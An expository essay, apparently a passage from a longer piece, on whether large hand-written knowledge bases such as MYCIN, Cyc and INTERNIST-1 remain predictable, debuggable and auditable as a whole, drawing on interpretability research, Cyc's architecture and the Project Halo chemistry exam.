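# Large explicit knowledge bases and whether people can understand them as a whole

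## What it takes to read a knowledge base

A knowledge base is a store of statements in a formal language, kept separate from the program that draws conclusions from them, so people can add or correct a statement without changing the program. Some knowledge bases hold millions of statements, most of them short enough to turn into a plain sentence, such as "a horse has one head" or "pneumonia can cause fever". Anyone who can read the sentence can judge whether it is true. It is harder to understand the whole store well enough to know what a system built on it will do, even when there are only six statements.

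Suppose a museum controls its doors with a small knowledge base, and its employees have written these rules:

1. A guide dog is a working animal.
2. A working animal is on duty whenever it is in the building.
3. Whoever is on duty in the building is a member of staff.
4. A member of staff needs a fire-safety certificate.
5. Whoever needs a fire-safety certificate and does not hold one must leave the building.
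6. No working animal holds a fire-safety certificate.

A blind visitor arrives with a guide dog, Bella, and the receptionist enters that Bella is a guide dog and that she is in the building. Rule 1 makes Bella a working animal, rule 2 puts her on duty, rule 3 makes her a member of staff, and rule 4 requires her to have a fire-safety certificate. Rule 6 implies that she has none, so rule 5 requires her to leave the building.

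Nobody at the museum wrote that guide dogs must leave, and probably nobody there would agree to it. Yet a reader who checked the rules one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of the six. Whoever wrote the rule about staff was thinking of people, and whoever wrote the rule about working animals may only have wanted visitors not to pet them. The conclusion depends on all six rules, so Bella could stay if any one of them were deleted.

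### Stored text, entailments and the order of search

The museum's rules and the two facts about Bella are all assertions. An assertion is a single statement in a formal language that a person can read by itself. The eight assertions make up the knowledge base, and the program that derives new conclusions from them is the inference engine. "Bella must leave the building" is an entailment, a conclusion that follows from the stored assertions whether or not anyone intended it. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, with axioms, such as "a guide dog is a working animal", that state how they connect. Many large knowledge bases are knowledge graphs, which consist mostly of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France).

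*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes a simpler form of the museum's problem. It is the opening chapter of a book about MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on antibiotics. From "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", the engine derives "if A, then C", which the chapter calls an implicit rule. The program acts on this rule exactly as if someone had typed it in.

The engine's search method also affects what a user sees. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and derives what follows from them, as with Bella. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining. It started from a question, such as which organism was causing an infection, and looked for rules that could answer it. It then turned the conditions of those rules into new questions, and continued until it needed information that only the physician could supply. The order of the search therefore determined the order of its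 questions to the physician.

That order was hard to work out from the rules. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules and the gaps that it exposed. The program tried the rules for a given question in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Some rules existed mainly to control when others ran. One rule required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The order of these conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked age first as a screen, because the rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics. With the conditions reversed, the program would ask about drinking before it had the patient's age, but the rule did not record this reason for the order.

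Kowalski, in *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, is more hopeful about the split between text and search, arguing that a program's logic determines its meaning and the control of the search affects only its efficiency. A programmer can therefore improve the search without changing the meaning. This is an advantage of explicit stores, but it concerns what follows from the text, and a particular engine may never derive it. Prolog, a programming language built on logical rules, tries them in the order of the program text, as *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog* explains, and pursues each line of search to its end before trying another. Arias and Carro (2018), in *Description, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Generic Design for Tabled CLP*, compare two logically equivalent versions of a short program. In one version a rule begins by calling itself, and the usual search goes on forever. An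 engine that keeps a table of the questions it has already started on finds all the answers with both versions. A reader who had only the text and did not know which engine would run it could not tell whether the search would ever produce an answer.

### Reading the parts and reading the whole

A knowledge base has local readability if a person can understand each part alone. It has global readability if a person can predict, debug and audit the behaviour of the whole. Each of the museum's rules is easy to understand alone, but Bella's visit suggests that their global readability is already weak.

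*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three properties of machine learning models that people tend to lump together, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by them. Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency, for Lipton, concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably settles on a unique solution. A hand-written knowledge base isn't trained, so the broader definition in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) fits better here. In that sense, algorithmic transparency means that a person can understand the procedure that leads from input to output.

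Knowledge bases do well on decomposability almost by construction, and a well-documented engine gives them algorithmic transparency too. Size reduces their simulatability. Lipton notes that this property may come in two versions, because a decision tree can be enormous while the path through it for any one case stays short. In a store of ten million assertions, Bella's case would still use the same six rules, each easy to check once somebody has laid them out, but picking out those six beforehand would be much harder. A system can therefore give a readable account of every conclusion it has reached and still leave its users unable to predict the next one.

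Lipton concludes that rule-based systems, linear models and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. An unwieldy rule list, or a linear model (a weighted sum of its inputs) with very many inputs, could be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton bases this argument on the limits of human attention, without an experiment. He also compares a large model of one kind with a small model of another, which leaves open which kind would be easier to follow at the same level of performance.

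Even decomposability is less reliable than it seems. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Rules have a similar weakness. Clancey gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. Anybody can read the rule, but the knowledge base omits the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Without that reason, a reader cannot judge when an infection is dangerous enough to justify breaking the rule.

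The available measurements with people all use small sets of rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who met their criteria, chiefly by passing practice questions. The rules were about the meals or medicines of imaginary aliens, so outside knowledge did not help. In the experiment on length, where the sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, each extra line added about one second to people's response time. In another experiment, each additional concept added about six seconds. Giving a concept its own name and a separate definition, instead of defining it inside the rule, slowed people by roughly 8 seconds with the meals and 13 with the medicines. This is a disadvantage for ontologies, which rely on naming concepts and defining them elsewhere.

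Accuracy showed no clear trend with size, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. It did drop when people were asked whether changing one input would alter the result. Ten lines fit on a screen, and according to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), a list becomes daunting at about ten rules. Nobody in these experiments had to find the relevant rules among thousands of others.

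### Predict, debug, audit

Predicting means saying in advance what the system will conclude from a new input, which experimenters call forward simulation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), each participant saw 20 test cases with the AI's decision hidden, and the score was the share of decisions the participant predicted correctly. The task was chosen so that knowledge of the subject could not help. This precaution matters very much for knowledge bases, because a person who knows horses can guess most of what a system will conclude about horses without having read any of it. To pass the test, a reader must also be right where the system departs from common sense. In the museum example, that means predicting Bella's expulsion before she arrives.

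To debug is to trace a wrong output to its cause and repair it without causing new errors. At the museum, the cause is easy to trace, and changing "whoever is on duty" to "any person who is on duty" removes the wrong output, but the change can cause an error elsewhere. Suppose the ticket office has a rule that everyone in the building except members of staff needs a ticket. Bella used to come in free as a member of staff, but after the repair Bella no longer counts as staff and needs a ticket. To pass, the person making the repair has to remove the wrong conclusion and keep the right ones. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe report in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* that EMYCIN, a tool for building systems like MYCIN, helped with this by comparing new results with stored correct results. This comparison can catch new errors only in the cases that somebody has stored.

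Auditing a system means establishing, before harm occurs, what it will or will not do across its inputs. An auditor of the museum's rules might want to know that the system will never turn out a visitor's assistance animal. To pass the system, the auditor needs evidence that covers every case in which a visitor brings one. Trial runs seldom provide such evidence, and Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of them rarely guarantee a fully debugged knowledge base.

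A checking program for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised on cancer treatment, listed every combination of conditions that affected a decision and looked up which rules applied to each. The dose of one drug in one chemotherapy depended on three conditions with two values each, which made eight combinations. The checker found two rules in conflict, two that duplicated each other, and two combinations that no rule covered. Over the life of the project, it also pointed to missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and the specialists found its tables much easier to read than the individual rules. The program successfully checked for gaps and contradictions, but not for whether the doses were medically right. With forty yes-or-no conditions instead of three, the table would have about a trillion rows.

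People may use tools in any of these tests, provided that the tools deliver something a person can check.

### Why checking the parts does not check the whole

A store of n assertions contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the museum's six rules make 15 pairs and a million assertions make about 500 billion. Someone who spent one second on each assertion, without sleeping, would finish the million in under twelve days, but would need nearly 16,000 years to spend one second on each pair. Cyc, a store of some thirty million hand-written assertions about common sense, contains around 450 trillion pairs.

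Reading the assertions in pairs is not enough either. The museum's six rules form 15 pairs, and none of those pairs leads to Bella being put out. A sharp reader might notice that rules 2 and 3 together make every working animal in the building a member of staff, but that result is odd, not harmful. Bella is put out only when all six rules are combined, and a million assertions contain about 1.4 × 10³³ sets of six.

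*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) gives a university example with two rules: anyone who takes a graduate course is a graduate student, and anyone who takes an undergraduate course is an undergraduate. Each rule looks right by itself, but when a student named Marvin enrols in one course of each kind, the system concludes that he is both, a combination its developers have ruled out. Preece and colleagues think people cannot reliably check large rule bases for such anomalies, and they survey five programs that do part of the checking. A person still has to review the results, because an anomaly may be harmless or even deliberate.

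The raw count of pairs exaggerates the problem, since most assertions in a large store have nothing to do with one another. ONCOCIN's checker grouped rules by the quantity they determined and the treatment they applied to, and compared rules only within a group. If a million assertions fell into ten thousand independent groups of a hundred, there would be 49.5 million pairs to check, about a ten-thousandth of the full number. But the groups have to be truly independent, and the builders of a store meant to combine knowledge from many fields have a reason to connect them.

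Computers also have trouble explaining whole systems. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that for linear models, finding a set of inputs that suffices to explain the model's decisions globally is computationally harder than finding one that suffices for a single decision. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that several kinds of explanation are easy to compute for one linear model but intractable for two that vote together, while they remain manageable for a small group of decision trees. Both results rest on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved quickly. They concern the worst case, and a knowledge base does not take votes, so they apply to knowledge bases only by analogy. Still, they prove that simple parts can make a whole that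 is hard to explain, and that the difficulty depends on the kind of part as well as the number.

Some people expect that a system made of readable assertions will still be possible to inspect and correct as it grows. MYCIN's designers built this hope into their definition of an expert system, and others now have it for AI with an explicit model of the world. Other people expect that beyond some size, the system's behaviour will be as opaque as a neural network's, even though its parts are readable.

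## Cyc: thirty million hand-written assertions about common sense

Cyc is a knowledge base of common sense that Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started in 1984 and worked on until he died in 2023. Most of its assertions are too obvious for a textbook. Lenat (1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Lenat wanted to fix the brittleness of 1980s expert systems, one of which diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had told it about reddish spots. He expected that once people had typed in enough common sense, Cyc would learn more by reading, and later by running its own experiments. In 1990 he thought the reading would take off by 1995, but by 2025 Cyc still did not learn in this way.

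Cyc uses an old method, which is to write down what people know as statements of logic and combine the statements to reach conclusions. Wolfram (2023) remarks in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised it. The scale was new. Cyc held about a million assertions in 1990, 1.5 million in 2001, 15 million in 2015 and about 30 million in 2022. Liu's 2025 obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts the total effort at 2,000 person-years and the total cost at $200 million.

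Lenat's publications support most of these figures. His 2022 history of the project has "30-Million-Rule System" in its title, and in 2023 he gave the same 2,000 person-years. The cost is less certain. Cycorp, the company Lenat set up in the mid-1990s to continue the work, puts research spending in the first decade at $100 million, but Liu found a total of $60 million by 2002. These figures conflict unless they count different things.

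The term "hand-written" also may not describe every assertion literally. At 2,000 working hours a year, 2,000 person-years is 4 million hours, which allows eight minutes for each of 30 million assertions. Lenat once estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to elicit it from someone and test it. At that rate, 30 million assertions would have taken 20,000 person-years. Most of them must therefore have taken much less time than a typical rule, perhaps because they were simple classifications or because software did part of the work.

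One of Lenat's principles makes Cyc a good test of whether readable parts make a readable whole. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), he and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, allowed developers to compile knowledge into opaque code for speed, but insisted that they always keep a declarative version, a plain statement of what is true. If Cyc's builders have kept to this, there is a readable statement behind everything the program does.

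### The case for a complete trace

The fullest defence of Cyc is *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks. They begin with a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of an odd answer and got a convincing reference to a journal article that did not exist. They argue that this can't happen in the same way with Cyc, because it records every step of each argument it makes for or against an answer, along with where each fact and rule came from and who entered it. Templates then turn the steps into stilted but readable English.

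Cycorp's ontologists write the assertions by looking in ordinary text for things the writer left unsaid. If somebody leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", it refers to the barn. The ontologist notes that horses have heads and barns don't, and then tries to say something more general, such as that animals have heads. A software tool can help the ontologist generalize, for example from "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". The ontologist has to decide where to stop, because different objects may share an owner or a price. Before an assertion enters the knowledge base, a person checks that it is usually true, general enough and in the right context.

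Lenat and Marcus illustrate the reasoning with a parent who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the parent smiling? They supply six axioms, which in slightly different words and order are:

1. People love their children.
2. A daughter is one of her parent's children.
3. Whoever sees an event knows who is doing what in it.
4. A person's first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
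6. People smile when something makes them happy.

The engine first assumes that the parent is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Axioms 1 and 2 imply that people love their daughters, so this parent loves this daughter. By axiom 3 the parent knows that she is walking. According to the scene description, she has never walked before, so this is her first step and, by axiom 4, an accomplishment. Therefore, by axiom 5 the parent is happy, and by axiom 6 the parent smiles. This contradicts the assumption, so the engine rejects it, and the list of steps is the answer to "why?".

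It is a good explanation, and anyone can check it. But the six axioms, at least in English, don't quite prove the conclusion. Axiom 5 requires the parent to find out about the accomplishment, and axiom 3 establishes only that the parent knows the daughter is walking, not that this is the first time. A parent home after two months at sea might assume she had been walking for weeks. Lenat and Marcus print only the first of the six in logic, so the formal versions of the others may well close this gap. Still, most readers will have closed it themselves without noticing. This is a general difficulty with proofreading common sense, because readers use their own to supply whatever the text lacks.

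A project with the Cleveland Clinic makes a stronger case for traces. Researchers had databases that linked patients' mutations to their diseases, but most of the correlations were noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain a given correlation. One chain ran from a mutation next to a gene, to a reaction that the gene's protein could catalyse, and about ten steps later to a disturbance of the bones and early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually implied something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that the researchers could check in the patient records. A correlation alone gave them no such prediction to check. Lenat and Marcus do not say how many chains survived these checks, so the example shows that a trace can make an explanation testable, but not how often Cyc was right.

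### From a readable language to a fast answer

People write Cyc's assertions in a language called CycL. Lenat's team designed it to be about as expressive as English, so it can handle statements about other statements, such as what one government wants another to worry about. In ordinary logical notation, the axiom about loving one's children is

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\text{is-a}(x,\text{Person}) \wedge \text{parent}(x,y)\big) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y)$$

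In words, every person loves anyone they are a parent of. A formula this short is easy to read with some training, but even experts can misread a longer one. The Cyc team asked the language model GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day. The result looked at first as if it might be nearly correct, but it made the date the subject of "touched", left out "you", and gave several relations the wrong names or the wrong number of arguments.

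The more a language can express, the longer a general-purpose program needs to reason in it. Lenat therefore kept CycL for people and gave the machine other forms of the same knowledge. Each assertion may have several low-level copies, each suited to a specialised module that solves one kind of problem quickly. To check whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover would have to follow dozens of links from one place to the next. One module instead stores every consequence of such links in advance and looks up the answer in a single step. Another solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023.

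The team often added new modules to make Cyc faster. When Cyc gave the right answers in an application but took too long, they showed its reasoning to human experts who could do the task quickly and asked what shortcuts the experts used. They then built those shortcuts into a new module, sometimes with its own notation. This is sensible engineering, but it moves skill out of the assertions and into programs. An anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News, catpolice, who reports having worked at Cycorp, writes that much of what Cyc produced in actual projects came from hand-crafted algorithms, some in the engine and some in the ontology. This is one person's testimony, and nobody outside the company can check it. If it's right, a reader of the common-sense assertions would be reading the less important part of the system.

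Cyc used to fall back on its general theorem prover when no module could help. Lenat writes in a footnote to the 2023 paper that over a million queries in a row that called on the prover had timed out, so the team quietly turned it off. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. Lenat puts the change about ten years before the paper, while Liu dates it to 2010.

Since then, the modules alone have determined which entailments Cyc can reach. In a 2007 paper, Lenat and colleagues counted 1,097 modules, which they called workers. Four programs called "tacticians" pick the workers most likely to help with a problem, and a single "strategist" is above the tacticians. Workers post intermediate results in a shared space, where other workers can build on them. Cyc interrupts workers that exceed the time they bid, and never calls on those it expects to be too slow. A user can adjust more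 than 150 parameters for a query, including the time limit, the number of steps and the number of answers.

When a query has a time limit, efficiency determines whether Cyc answers at all, so control matters even though, as Kowalski pointed out, it affects only a program's efficiency and not its meaning. Someone could read every relevant assertion, work out correctly what follows, and still be wrong about what Cyc will answer, because no module derives it in time. Predicting the answer also requires knowledge of the control layer, about which Cycorp has published very little. Liu went through decades of papers, talks and reports and found only two brief explanations of how the layer coordinates the modules. In 2007 the team discovered that six combinations of the roughly 150 settings were enough for almost all of its test queries, so the interface could offer just those six. This makes Cyc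 easier to operate, but it doesn't tell the user which questions each combination will fail on.

### Contexts, exceptions and long chains

Each assertion in Cyc also has to be read within its microtheory, a context with shared assumptions that individual assertions can leave out. In a context for 2023, assertions don't have to begin with "in the year 2023". Cyc can hold without contradiction that Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world one. Contexts also inherit from one another. The one for Canadian professional hockey is a special case of the contexts for hockey, for Canadian sports and for the period after 1900, among others. Lenat and Marcus count about 10,000 named contexts, and functions can create more as needed. Some rules concern the contexts themselves and have to determine where Q holds if P is true in one context and "P implies Q" is true in another.

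A reader needs to know which context, or microtheory, an assertion is in before judging whether it is true, and outsiders have found that hard. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, in *Usability of Upper Level Ontologies* (2010), studied ResearchCyc, a version of the knowledge base that Cycorp made available to researchers. Every microtheory in it was listed as a direct subtype of the most general one, even if it also belonged several levels further down. The clothing microtheory, for example, was a subtype of the artefact microtheory, which was a subtype of the artefact vocabulary microtheory, and so on up to the top, but it was also linked directly to the top. This made working out the real hierarchy difficult and error-prone. Even a trained ontologist who knew Cyc could easily need several minutes to choose the right microtheory for one piece of knowledge.

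Nearly all the assertions are true only by default. Teachers mostly sit at work, but gym teachers don't, though a particular gym teacher may. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Lenat and Marcus use the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in the example most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc uses the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. Someone who had read only the assertion about Spaniards would have predicted the wrong answer, even though that assertion is correct as a default.

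Defaults also wear out over a long argument. Suppose that each step holds 98% of the time, independently of the others. Then the chance that all the steps of a 50-step argument hold is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

or about 36%. For 100 steps it is about 13%, and Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments in seconds. To be 90% sure of such an argument as a whole, each of its steps would have to hold about 99.9% of the time. An ontologist who checks an axiom for "default correctness" can probably tell 98% from 50%, but hardly 98% from 99.9%.

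The 36% figure understates Cyc's reliability. Many steps are definitions with no exceptions, such as that daughters are children. The steps also may not be independent, because exceptions may occur together. A conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails, and Cyc may have another argument for it. Most importantly, the trace lets a person check each step against the case at hand, and someone who has confirmed all fifty no longer depends on the averages. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge the underlying problem. They suggest being suspicious of any logical conclusion that rarely appears in human writing, and using language models to spot such conclusions.

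### Surprises and repairs

The evidence about predicting Cyc's conclusions is mainly anecdotal. Clive Thompson's *The Know-It-All Machine* (2001) reports that Cyc concluded a bronze statue would still be a statue after somebody melted it into slag. Its builders had correctly entered that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and Cyc applied this to the statue as well. Nobody had thought to enter that a statue has to keep roughly its original form. Paul Wallich's *Silicon Babies* (1991) reports that Cyc once concluded that everybody in the world was a friend of Doug Lenat, because everybody in its knowledge base was.

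Wallich also describes a program other than Cyc that concluded that gravity had drowned. Another researcher had represented "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward". Under a separate rule, anyone who fell into a river, could not swim and had no friends to help would drown. The program applied this rule to gravity, which has neither arms nor friends.

In 2003, *U.S. News & World Report* described two scenarios from Cyc's work on terrorism. One was anthrax sent through the post, which Cyc raised as a possibility six months before it happened. The other was an attack on the Hoover Dam by a thousand dolphins carrying explosives. People repeat stories like these because they are funny or impressive, so they don't tell us how often Cyc surprised its builders. In the case of the statue, though, we know the surprise came from a missing assertion, which nobody could have found just by reading the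 assertions that were there.

Cyc is more sensitive to such omissions because it uses general rules in place of many separate assertions. Stating that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take about a hundred million assertions. Cyc's builders instead linked it to the biological classification of species and added one rule: if neither of two groups is a special case of the other, assume that they have no members in common. This rule is far easier to read than a hundred million assertions, but it makes Cyc draw conclusions from the absence of a link. If somebody forgot to enter that dogs are a kind of wolf, Cyc would conclude that no dog is a wolf, and a person looking for a false assertion behind the error would not find one.

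A readable store should help most with repairs, and in simple cases it does. Anyone with access can follow the trace back to the assertion that caused the error and change it. When an ontologist enters a new assertion, a tool points out existing ones that seem to contradict it. Lenat and Marcus welcome these warnings because the conflicting assertions usually belong in different contexts, such as different years, and the ontologist can then separate them.

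The tool does not help with omissions. "Bronze stays bronze" contradicted nothing in the store. The tool also does not aim to make the whole store consistent. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued in 1991 that a very large knowledge base needs consistency only within each region and probably cannot have it globally. This is reasonable for a store that has to cover both physics and Star Wars, but it means that finding no contradictions is weak evidence of consistency. Two statements in separate contexts may conflict for years without harm, until a question requires both.

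When someone corrects an assertion in CycL, its low-level copies must also change, including any table of consequences that a module has stored in advance. A mistake in the module's own program needs a programmer rather than an ontologist. That may be unpleasant work, judging by catpolice, who calls Cycorp's code by far the biggest mess they had ever seen, with whole systems that duplicated one another, written 20 years apart, and no sign of which ones still worked.

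### The chemistry exam

The best public test of Cyc's explanations took place in Project Halo, which was funded by Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Three teams had four months to turn 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into a knowledge base. Their systems then took a new 100-question exam modelled on the Advanced Placement tests that American high-school students take for college credit. Cycorp entered a system built on Cyc and competed against Ontoprise, a German company, and a team from SRI International, Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. The teams translated the questions into their formal languages by hand, and a committee checked that the translations neither lost nor added anything.

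Three chemistry professors marked each of the exam's 168 parts twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation. All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most of the marks for correctness were above 40%, comparable to a 3 on the real exam's five-point scale, where the average student gets 2.82. SRI's team came first, Ontoprise second and Cycorp third. According to UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, the professors worked independently and differed in strictness but ranked the systems in the same order.

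On the 50 multiple-choice questions, the two rivals got about 70% right and Cyc slightly over 50%. Part of the gap came from Cyc's tactics. When it could not prove any of the five options, it tried to rule some out, and it was sometimes left with several answers, which earned no credit. Cyc did slightly better than its rivals on the longer questions, which were mainly calculations. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as the others, but the size gave it no measurable advantage and helped make it slow. Ontoprise's system finished in two hours and SRI's in five, while Cyc needed more than twelve.

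The marks for explanation were lower for all three systems, and the professors found Cyc's explanations the hardest to understand. Cyc explained every question that it answered correctly, and the professors rarely found a mistake in the reasoning, but the explanations were hard to follow because Cyc put every detail into English. Some ran to more than 16 pages, and the chemistry was hard to find among the arithmetic. "Calculations are correct but once again buried" was a typical comment. One professor remarked that no question on the exam needed more than half a page of reasoning.

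SRI's team had expected this problem. Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004) write in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* that users of the early expert systems could not make sense of raw proofs. SRI's engineers therefore chose which parts of a proof to show and wrote the English for them by hand. The professors liked these explanations best, ahead of the ones that came directly from a proof. But the engineers had to write many rules twice, once in logic and once in English. Nothing in the software ensured that the two agreed, so the accuracy of an explanation depended on the engineers' care. An explanation could even include facts that the system had not used to reach its answer.

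This is a serious problem for the argument from traces. A complete trace is faithful but too long to read, and a person or program must decide what to leave out of a shorter one. Neither choice is hopeless, though. The Halo teams had only four months, and the professors could not ask for more detail where they wanted it, an option that would have suited Cyc. The participants reported that Cyc's filters improved considerably in later projects. The professors were also marking exam answers, and nobody asked them to use an explanation to predict Cyc's next answer or to repair a fault. Someone repairing a fault may need all the detail in a tedious 16-page proof.

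All three systems failed the same five questions. One concerned phenol, a very weak acid, in a very dilute solution. The usual calculation ignores the ions that the water itself contributes, so it gives a pH of about 7.4, which would make the solution slightly alkaline. The systems had to say whether this result was acceptable and, if not, what had gone wrong. A student who understands the method can answer this. The systems could record each step of the calculation, but they had no way to tell when the method no longer applied.

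Encoding the textbook for Halo cost about $10,000 per page. SRI's team had employed four chemists, and the other two teams said afterwards that they would employ chemists too next time, because engineers working without them had misunderstood the material. *Project Halo Update* (2010) describes the next system, AURA, which was meant to let scientists in physics, chemistry and biology enter the knowledge themselves.

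### What outsiders can inspect

A chemistry textbook covers only a small, well-organised part of Cyc's subject matter. For the rest, Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), found no published systematic evaluation of its contents, abilities or limits. Several organisations had evaluated Cyc privately but had not released the results. It was unclear how much of Cyc concerned common sense and how much concerned special fields such as medical records or terrorism. Marcus was not an opponent of the approach, since he wrote the defence of Cyc with Lenat eight years later.

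Some evaluations are public. One is Halo, and Cycorp's own report on KRAKEN, a system for entering knowledge into Cyc, covers its performance in three annual evaluations for DARPA, the American military research agency. But the KRAKEN evaluations concerned how well people could enter knowledge, while an auditor would want to know what Cyc produces from it.

Cyc's commercial uses show how much an auditor would have to check. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that takes requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation on the sac around the heart) and is supposed to give its reasons for selecting each patient. In 2019 Lenat said that this project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about half a percent of the store, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used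 to answer the clinic's questions were already there. Lenat took this as proof that encoding common sense was worthwhile, and it is better evidence of reuse than anything in Halo. But the reuse also makes auditing harder, because checking only the 120,000 medical assertions would leave out most of what the answers depend on, which other people wrote for other purposes over several decades.

A hospital can at least read why the system selected a patient. It would be much harder to notice a patient the system wrongly left out, because that patient is on no list and has no trace to read unless someone thinks to ask about them.

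Few people can now even try to audit Cyc. Cycorp began distributing OpenCyc, a free subset of the knowledge base, in 2001, but stopped in 2017, saying that people were mistaking the subset for the whole. ResearchCyc ended around 2019. Between 2014 and 2016 the company also took down most of its public documentation, and it has never released the full system. Outsiders can still study the old manuals and archived copies of OpenCyc, which lack most of the assertions.

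Cycorp, based in Austin, Texas, continued after its founder's death and describes itself as a seller of machine reasoning. Liu considers the whole project a failure because it did not achieve the general intelligence Lenat hoped for, but a system can fall short of that goal and still be easy to inspect. In 2025 Liu wrote to the company to ask who was running it, how large the knowledge base was and whether anyone had tried it on public benchmarks, but got no reply.

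## INTERNIST-1 and QMR-DT: explicit links between diseases and findings

Medicine is a better test of a readable knowledge base than common sense is, because a biopsy or autopsy often shows whether a diagnosis was right. The builders of diagnostic programs have also published far more about their systems' mistakes than Cycorp has.

INTERNIST-1 was one of the most ambitious of these programs, meant to cover all of internal medicine. A team at the University of Pittsburgh began it in the early 1970s. Most of its medical knowledge came from Jack Myers, a famous diagnostician with a photographic memory. Miller (2010), who joined the project as a medical student, writes in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that the first version reasoned from the causes of disease and that the team gave it up after a year. Its running time grew exponentially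 with the number of findings, and one irrelevant symptom could keep it from ever reaching an answer. The team replaced it with a much simpler list of findings for each disease.

### Profiles and points

The profile of a disease lists symptoms, physical signs, laboratory results and items from the patient's history, each with two numbers. The evoking strength rates how strongly the finding suggests the disease, from 0 (too common to suggest anything) to 5 (occurs only with this disease). The frequency measures how often patients with the disease have the finding, from 1 (rarely) to 5 (practically always). Each finding also has an import, which is the same for every disease and ranges from 1 (easy to ignore) to 5 (the final diagnosis must explain it).

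*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base with over 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, loss of appetite has frequency 4 because most patients with the disease lose their appetite, and evoking strength 0 because people with many other complaints do too. A physician who knows nothing about computers can read that line and disagree with it.

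The program converted the numbers into points and added them up for each disease:

| Number on the scale | Patient has a finding on the profile (evoking strength) | Patient lacks a finding on the profile (frequency) | Patient has a finding not on the profile (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

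Suppose a patient has jaundice (evoking strength 1), has been drinking recently (2), and has a fever and no appetite (both 0). These findings give alcoholic hepatitis 4 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 16 points. Vomiting has frequency 4 in this disease, so if the patient has not been vomiting, the disease loses 15 points. The program also gave a bonus to diseases linked to one it had already diagnosed.

A patient can have several diseases at once, so the program also had to determine which diseases were competitors and which might occur together. It treated two diseases as competitors if the findings that one left unexplained were a subset of those that the other left unexplained. Suppose a patient has jaundice, fever and a cough. If one disease explains the jaundice and fever, and another explains only the jaundice, they are competitors, because the second explains nothing that the first doesn't. If the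 second instead explains the jaundice and the cough, each disease explains a finding that the other doesn't, and the patient may have both.

The program accepted the leading disease once it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, a margin slightly larger than the score for a single decisive finding. Otherwise it asked more questions. After accepting a disease, it set aside every finding on that disease's profile and started again with the rest. It could not take back a diagnosis, even if later answers contradicted it.

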